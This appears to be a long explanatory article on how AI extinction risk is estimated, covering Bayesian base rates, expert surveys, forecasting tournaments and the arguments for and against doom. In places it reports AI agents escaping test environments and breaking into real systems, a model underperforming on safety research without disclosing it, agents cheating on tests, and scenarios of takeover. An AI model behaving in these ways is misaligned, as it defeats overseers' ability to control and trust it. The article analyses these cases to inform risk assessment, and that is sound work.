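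Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of these comparisons is usable. They say that animal extinctions, for instance, are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that analysts end up choosing a reference class by intuition. Critics call the arguments over which class to use "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

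### From a track record to a probability

Suppose someone decides that 100 past alarms are comparable to the new one and that 5 of them were real. The odds that the new alarm is real are then 5 to 95, before they consider anything specific to it.

Specific evidence changes those odds according to how much likelier it would be if the danger were real. Take the AI models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. If someone thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing such incidents if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, the evidence is four times likelier in the first case. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, is to multiply the odds by that ratio:

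5 : 95 → (5 × 4) : 95 = 20 : 95

The probability is then 20/(20 + 95), or about 17%. All these inputs are invented, and changing them has a large effect.

| Comparable alarms that were real | Evidence 2 times likelier if danger is real | 4 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 in 100 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 20 in 100 | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 18 in 31 (Mazur's health warnings) | 73% | 85% | 93% |

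Two people can agree completely about the evidence and still put the probability of a real danger at 4% and 85%, because they started from different estimates. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 1% would need evidence that is 99 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Evidence can also lower an estimate, and if it were four times as likely when there is no danger, an initial 5% would fall to about 1.3%.

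It is easy to count the same fact twice in this calculation. If the comparison is with warnings from scientists, the starting odds already include the expertise of the people warning about AI, so that expertise can't also serve as specific evidence. "Real" must also mean the same thing throughout. A class of alarms about serious harm gives starting odds for serious harm from AI, and the odds of extinction must be lower.

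### How likely a danger must be to justify action

A probability well below 50% can still be high enough to justify action. Suppose a danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that an action costing *C* would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. Without the action, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*pL*, plus the cost *C*. Acting is better when the reduction in expected loss is larger than the cost:

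*rpL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*rL*)

If the action costs $100 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a $20 trillion loss, the threshold is $100 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 5%. The 17% in the example above is well over this threshold, but the 4% that someone would reach from a record of 1 in 100 is below it. If the action removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 50%, so doubts about whether a policy works can matter as much as doubts about the danger.

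Hansen and Tickner's figures allow the formula to be applied roughly to swine flu. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the vaccination programme in 1976, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its price when the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 4% for one like 1957's or 7% for one like 1968's. Ford had no numerical estimate of that chance, and the formula compares one action only with doing nothing, so it leaves out the option of stockpiling the vaccine.

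The formula becomes unreliable when the loss has no clear limit. Even $20 trillion is far too low for extinction, since it comes to $2,500 for each person alive. A loss a thousand times larger lowers the threshold to 0.005%, and an infinite loss lowers it to zero, so any action that reduced the risk at all would be worth any price. The same reasoning could justify both stopping AI, because it might kill everyone, and speeding it up, because it might prevent extinction from some other cause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines the related question of how much a planner would pay to eliminate the risk from AI. In the simple formula that amount is *pL*, which grows without limit as the loss does.

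Acting on an alarm can also carry risks. In the 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. The regulators instead required less nitrite, combined with an additive that helps keep the carcinogens from forming.

If an action adds a probability *q* of an equally large loss, the threshold becomes *C*/(*rL*) + *q*/*r*. If *q* is 1%, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 15%. Someone who thinks that slowing AI development in one country could let a less careful country take the lead should therefore require a higher probability of catastrophe before supporting a slowdown.

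### Why survivors never find an extinction in their past

Landau-Taylor's observation that civilisation is still here is limited as evidence about extinction. Anyone who consults the record will find that humanity has survived, however great the danger was, because nobody would be left to consult it after an extinction.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković described the effect with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). If 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe that only one planet in ten survives, about 500 suffer it and 50 of those survive. Adding the 500 that escaped it leaves 550 planets with observers, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have traces of a catastrophe for them to find. Observers who took that frequency as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, observers would find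 no traces of one, whatever the risk had been.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded that estimates based on past asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars are too low for this reason. Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. One reason for doubt is that survivors seem to learn something from surviving. Suppose a gun is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers, and a player pulls the trigger ten times, spinning the cylinder before each pull. A player who survives can be about 86% confident that the gun was empty, even though a dead player could not have concluded anything.

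If survival does count as evidence, its strength depends on how long people have been exposed to the danger. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to set a limit on natural extinction risk. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. The same method provides little information about newer dangers. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 1% annual risk of extinction since 1945, humanity would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026. Nobody has yet lived alongside the superintelligent AI that people are warning about, so there is no period of survival to use as evidence.

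Smaller disasters and near misses mostly avoid this problem because they leave nearly everyone alive to record them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how astronomers use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They think the method can't be applied to AI because it relies on a physical relationship between an asteroid's size and how often asteroids of that size strike. Freitas-Groff tried something similar with harmful incidents involving existing AI systems and got at most about a 0.1% chance of one killing everyone, but called the method "tenuous" and a poor fit.

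AI incidents can be informative even without such a calculation. When a model breaks out of a test environment, engineers learn which safeguards failed, how quickly anyone noticed, and what the model did with its access. A count of failed prophecies doesn't include these facts, which are directly relevant to whether people could keep control of a more capable system.

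## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI extinction

Researchers have asked AI specialists and skilled forecasters how likely AI is to cause extinction. Most of the median estimates lie between 0.4% and 10%, depending on who answers and what the question covers.

### The newest surveys

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict the future. The institute chose 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. About 60 *superforecasters*, people with a record of predicting world events unusually well, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions as the experts.

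Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table gives the experts' medians from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
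|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of that size could leave more than seven billion people alive, so these are not estimates of extinction. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

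Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They saw a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%.

AI researchers as a group may also have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate while 39% chose a faster one (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, and wanting a slowdown doesn't imply any particular probability of extinction.

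### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 5% risk of extinction that journalists quote most often comes from the same 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, once AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

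| What the researchers estimated | People who answered | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. But the median answer was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median doubled when the share who said at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%.

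Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but in every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and they disagreed far less. The models were probably repeating what people have written, including the results of such surveys, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

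The 5% figure covers both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how the researchers divided their estimates between the two. Some of the researchers' written comments suggest that extinction was the smaller part.

The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome has been fairly stable. It was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although another team's survey of similar researchers in 2019 found 2%. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but according to the FAQ, the results are still to come.

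### The 2022 tournament

AI Impacts asked only about AI. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, so readers can compare its estimates for different dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions from June to October 2022, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other.

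Forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it correctly, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were alive.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
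| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but the experts' estimate of that risk was about eight times the other group's. The tournament's climate questions covered topics such as temperatures and the cost of clean technology, so there is no comparable figure for climate change.

Superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to leave almost nobody alive, but they thought nuclear war was more likely to kill more than 10% of humanity (4%, against 2.13% for AI). Experts still put AI first on the 10% question (12%, against 8% for nuclear war).

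Only about 30 AI experts gave these estimates for AI. Grace and colleagues report that the uncertainty around the experts' 3% median runs from about 0.5% to 10%, while the range for superforecasters is 0.1% to 0.75%. The nuclear and biological experts' median estimate for AI was 2%, so the higher estimates did not come only from people who work on AI.

Estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked. The 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% even if progress was rapid, whereas the AI experts surveyed in 2022 put it at 12% without assuming rapid progress. The later estimate was lower even though AI improved enormously between the two surveys, most likely because the institute had recruited a different mix of experts.

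According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the tournament, months of discussion changed few minds, and participants who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Their skill at this is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because someone can know what other people think about extinction without knowing how likely it is.

### What sceptics and worried forecasters disagreed about

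In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

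Participants read each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent evaluators concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Both sides spent weeks on the arguments and neither moved much towards the other, so ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for their disagreement. Their forecasts up to 2030 were fairly similar and they disagreed mainly about the decades after that, so different expectations for the next few years explain little either. Sceptics expected slower change and thought people would have time to respond to problems. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous enough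 in itself to justify a high estimate. As in the dispute over reference classes, people with such different starting points can accept the same argument and still reach very different conclusions.

The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. Most of the sceptics evidently did not regard AI as harmless, but their answer doesn't show that they expected extinction eventually, because the question also covered milder outcomes.

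### Both groups underestimated AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

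But participants overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

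The errors about AI have a limited bearing on the extinction estimates. Suppose that only an AI more capable than people could cause extinction. The probability of extinction by 2100 is then the product of two others:

*P*(extinction) = *P*(such an AI exists by 2100) × *P*(extinction if it exists)

Someone who underestimated AI progress probably set the first factor too low. If a superforecaster had given such an AI a 50% chance of existing by 2100, raising that to 100% would only double the final estimate, from 0.38% to 0.76%. The same change could raise the estimate to the experts' 3% only if the superforecaster had started at about one chance in eight or less. Otherwise, most of the disagreement must be about the second factor, which mathematics contests can't measure.

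Faster progress could also raise the second factor, by leaving less time to make AI safe. The 2026 panel gave this as a reason to think rapid progress increased the risk of catastrophe. The 2022 superforecasters therefore have some reason to raise their estimates, but the size of the increase depends on how much they think preparation time matters.

Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than the experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Asking the original superforecasters about extinction again would show how far their low estimates depended on expecting slow progress.

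The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried, and found no correlation. This isn't strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because the best and worst groups differed little in accuracy, and some of the questions, for example one about the price of hydrogen, are a poor test of judgement about AI.

People worried about AI can forecast its progress accurately, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts from a group in which three quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly close to the results. This accuracy over one year is a modest reason to listen to them about how fast AI will progress, but it is little evidence about whether people will keep control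 of AI.

### Why the estimates are hard to check

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and being right about as often as they expected. If a meteorologist gives a 3% chance of snow on each of a thousand days, it should snow on about 30 of them. Nobody can build such a record for extinction, and even surviving until 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group was right. The probability of survival is 99.62% if the superforecasters are right and 97% if the experts are, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

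People also find small probabilities hard to express. When the tournament's organisers asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that the researchers it surveyed made the same mistake, because someone who had a tiny probability in mind but wanted to give a whole number would presumably have written 0% or 1%. This is a reasonable argument against reading 5% as one in a million, but it doesn't establish whether 5% is a better estimate than 1%.

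Self-selection is another problem, most visible in groups that formed around the subject. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median of about 50% before the talk, while AI researchers had given 5% on nearly the same question. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

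AI Impacts tried to avoid this bias by not mentioning risk in its invitations and by paying people to take part. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, so campaigners cannot have produced the result by answering in large numbers. But these researchers are not experts on that question, however much they know about building AI. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

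A median can also obscure a split between two groups. If eleven people say 0.12% and eleven say 20%, the median is about 10%, an estimate nobody gave. One more person would move it to 0.12% or 20%, depending on which group they joined. In the tournament, the middle 90% of estimates for AI extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven participants who gave exactly zero.

Estimates from famous individuals vary even more and are harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people on the list do not all mean the same thing by "doom", and their time limits and conditions differ. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, for example, covered the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher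 figures from that autumn. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### The case for asking anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider such probabilities too unreliable to guide policy. AI Impacts replies that policymakers cannot avoid guessing. A government that decides to speed up or regulate AI is already acting on a view of how dangerous it is, and a stated probability is easier to criticise than an unstated assumption. The survey also disproved the once-common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction.

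In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the tournament, gives another reason. Researchers who keep asking the same questions can track how beliefs about risks and policies change. The trend can be informative even if nobody trusts the estimates themselves, as long as the wording and the kind of people who answer stay the same. Narayanan co-authored Murphy and colleagues' report, which is about forecasts that events can prove wrong. A person can consistently doubt estimates of extinction and still value predictions about the next five years.

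How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to pay for safety tests hardly needs to know whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%, because either would justify the expense. The difference could matter a great deal for a decision as costly as banning advanced AI, but these surveys cannot reliably distinguish between the two figures.

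## Arguments over whether AI extinction risk is overstated

Estimates of extinction risk are only as good as the reasons behind them. The argument that AI poses a serious extinction risk depends on several claims about what AI companies will build and what will happen as a result. Most objections deny one or two of them.

### The argument in five premises

The best-known version of the case is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both men also reviewed a shorter introduction from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called *The Problem*. The reasoning comes to five premises:

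1. AI companies will build systems far more capable than any human. AI has often passed quickly through the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
2. These systems will have goals that differ from ours. Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI. They adjust it automatically until it behaves well in training, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for having offspring but left them with a taste for sugar and fat.
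3. Developers will fail to notice or correct this in time. Changing the system or switching it off would keep it from reaching its goals, so a system that plans well has a reason to behave until nobody can stop it.
4. People will lose control. MIRI's minimum picture of such a system is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, which gives them about two hundred years of thinking each week.
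5. Everyone will die as a result. The system needn't hate anyone. It might use up what people need to live, remove them so that they can't build a rival, or run so much machinery that the waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached a much lower figure from similar reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

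| Carlsmith's premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies can afford to build powerful AI that plans and acts | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| AI with the right goals is much harder to build than AI that only seems to have them | 40% |
| Some systems seek power over people and do great damage | 65% |
| This continues until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

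Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who gave every premise 90% would reach 53%, so moderate disagreements about each premise can lead to very different totals. Carlsmith was estimating the risk of a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive.

Multiplying probabilities can make the risk look too small if there are several routes to disaster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites researchers who make this criticism and prefer fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to map the separate ways a system can fail.

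The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a much weaker claim. His argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) requires only a 1% chance that within a decade companies will develop AI that we can't be confident of surviving. He concludes that the danger warrants urgent research and precautions. An objection that refutes MIRI's 90% figure may not refute this argument.

### Runaway self-improvement (premise 1)

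AI can now do hard reasoning, which some sceptics used to say it could only imitate. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A better objection is that progress will slow down before AI becomes vastly more capable than people at everything.

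The idea of runaway AI progress goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could produce a more intelligent one. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that its growth would keep accelerating. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to von Foerster's extrapolation of world population.

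Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He adds that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips are also approaching physical limits, since their smallest parts are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

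Bottlenecks could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast, and greater intelligence would bring no further gain until someone sped up the other 10%. But a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which might be too fast for regulators and safety researchers.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. How reassuring this is depends on how performance is measured, because steady gains in rating can turn an even match into one that the weaker player almost always loses. Under the standard chess formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score 91%, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score 99%.

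In late 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) challenged the idea of self-improving AI more directly, arguing that no AI had ever sustained self-improvement without human help and that attempts had levelled off after one or two rounds. Less than a year later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up work on its successors. That weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because AI can make engineers faster without replacing them.

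Thorstad's objections greatly weaken the case for the fastest scenarios, in which AI far surpasses human abilities within days or months, but they weaken Carlsmith's argument much less because it does not require runaway growth.

### Harmful goals, and how AI behaved in 2026 (premises 2 and 3)

Franzen rejects the premise that advanced AI will have harmful goals. He believes any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. But intelligent people are not reliably kind, and MIRI points out that an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without sharing the values behind them.

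A harder objection to answer is that a highly capable AI may not need long-term goals at all. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they assume that it does and barely defend the assumption. Companies might instead build a much better ChatGPT that answers questions superbly and pursues nothing else. MIRI replies that to complete a long, difficult task, a system must keep working towards a result whatever gets in the way, and that this is all it means by a goal. Developers may well be able to build the safer kind that only answers questions, but they are also spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently.

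Three kinds of evidence from 2026 bear on whether AI systems do what their developers intend and whether developers notice when they don't.

In November, OpenAI reported that one of its leading models had done worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks, and that the model had not disclosed this. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect the problem, and its researchers did not find the exact cause. This supports both premises, and it matters because companies hope to use AI to make later AI safe. But it falls far short of showing that AI could cause extinction, because doing a job badly is not an attempt to gain power, and OpenAI linked the poor work to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The company thought that openly refusing many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right.

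In December, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Some models hardly ever cheated, while others cheated in more than half of their runs. Cheating shows that training didn't produce what developers wanted, but cheating on a test doesn't require control of the world. The large differences between models also suggest that developers can reduce the problem. A low rate is less reassuring if a model can tell when someone is testing it, as MIRI fears more capable systems will be able to.

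In the most serious incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left their test environments and broke into real computer systems. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) objects to describing OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been watching.

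Mitchell's account of the incident gives less reason to worry about what AI can do and more reason to worry about its developers. The argument for extinction risk assumes that developers will fail to notice a problem in time, and here they did miss one for a while. An extinction scenario also requires a system that people can't stop even after they notice the problem, and this incident involved no such system.

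### AI as a normal technology (premises 3 and 4)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, compare AI to electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that such technologies can transform society, but only as fast as people reorganise their work, businesses and laws around them.

If they are right, AI's abilities can grow quickly while its power over the world grows slowly. Organisations would trust a system with important decisions only after it had done well on less important ones, which would give developers time to notice and correct harmful goals. People could also keep control in ways that do not depend on the system's goals, such as auditing and monitoring it, limiting its access to what it needs, and installing automatic cut-offs.

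MIRI answers that an AI system's good behaviour in minor roles reveals little about what it would do if it could seize power, just as a politician's conduct in a board game reveals little about how they would use an army. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If it does, it could also manage other AI systems, and human organisations would no longer determine the pace of change.

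The argument from slow adoption does not cover cases like the summer's break-ins. Slow adoption limits what people choose to let AI do, but the owners of the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked had not given them access. The break-ins also support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, since ordinary access limits and monitoring might have prevented them.

Their position leaves room for a sharp break in AI progress. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. In November, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani launched a research organisation that will study the prospects and bottlenecks of self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience, with alignment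 as only one part. They and MIRI now disagree more about how likely a break is and whether society could absorb it than about whether one is possible.

### From loss of control to extinction (premise 5)

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks machines will probably become superintelligent eventually, but not soon. His main objection, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), is that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would kill every last person. He thinks people who predict this know nothing about how wars work. He found even the best attempt he knows of, by Yudkowsky and Soares, unconvincing. In their story, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures.

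Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an illustration. MIRI argues that nobody can predict the details, but compares the situation to chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will make. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that people before modern medicine could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

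The chess comparison supports the claim that people would lose, but does little to support the claim that everyone would die. The rules of chess define what losing means, while people who lost control of the world could end up in many situations. Other popular comparisons have the same weakness. The Argument's reviewer compares humanity to five-year-olds trying to outwit their parents, but parents do not normally kill their children. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken", but billions of chickens are alive. MIRI points out that people turned surplus horses into glue once they had cars. Horses still exist because some people are fond of them, but MIRI doubts that AI would be fond of humans.

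The case for extinction must therefore depend on physical reasons, such as an AI using up the resources people need. Those reasons apply only if the AI operates on an enormous scale and doesn't care whether people survive. They make extinction possible, as RAND also concluded from its exercise, but not nearly as certain as the book's title implies.

According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but whether that would lead to extinction is more controversial. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that people concerned with the very long-term future now pay more attention to AI dangers other than extinction. One possible reason is that alignment looks more promising than it did.

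Marcus makes a strong argument against confident predictions of extinction, but it gives little reason to think AI won't take control. A takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

### Misuse by people

Franzen worries more about people using AI to kill and oppress each other than about AI turning on humanity. He objects to the premise that people will lose control, because he expects that they could fight a hostile AI with equally powerful AI systems on their side. MIRI would reply that the defending systems may have the wrong goals too, because developers would train them the same way.

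The researcher Sebastian Benthall goes further and questions whether AI is the right thing to fear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk:

*Risk* = *hazard* × *exposure* × *vulnerability*

Here, hazard is how likely the harmful event is, exposure is what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the event would affect what is exposed. In the usual extinction scenarios, a virus or nuclear weapons kill people, and AI only makes the attack cheaper or easier. Benthall argues that if someone could design such a virus with AI, someone would probably manage it later without AI. Anyone worried about extinction should therefore be just as worried about weak public health systems and nuclear arsenals.

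The advice is sound, because better defences against disease would help no matter who made the virus. But a delay is also valuable if people use it to prepare. And an AI that had taken control could keep looking for survivors, while a terrorist who releases a virus has no obvious way to reach the isolated communities that the RAND team saw as the main obstacle to extinction.

Misuse is therefore probably more likely to cause a disaster that kills many people, but loss of control is a more direct route to extinction. Critics who reject claims of extinction risk don't necessarily consider AI safe. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and thinks companies can't be left to regulate themselves. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on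 superhuman AI.

### Company motives

The science writer Philip Ball suspects that alarm about AI helps the companies that make it, because warnings of extinction make the technology seem powerful and can distract from its present harms. The experiments on extinction headlines found little sign that readers were distracted in this way. Marcus agrees that the warnings have made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each one. Benthall notes that the alarm of September 2026 came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

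This objection is a reason to trust the people making the argument less, so it matters who they are and what they stand to gain. It is not evidence against any of the argument's premises.

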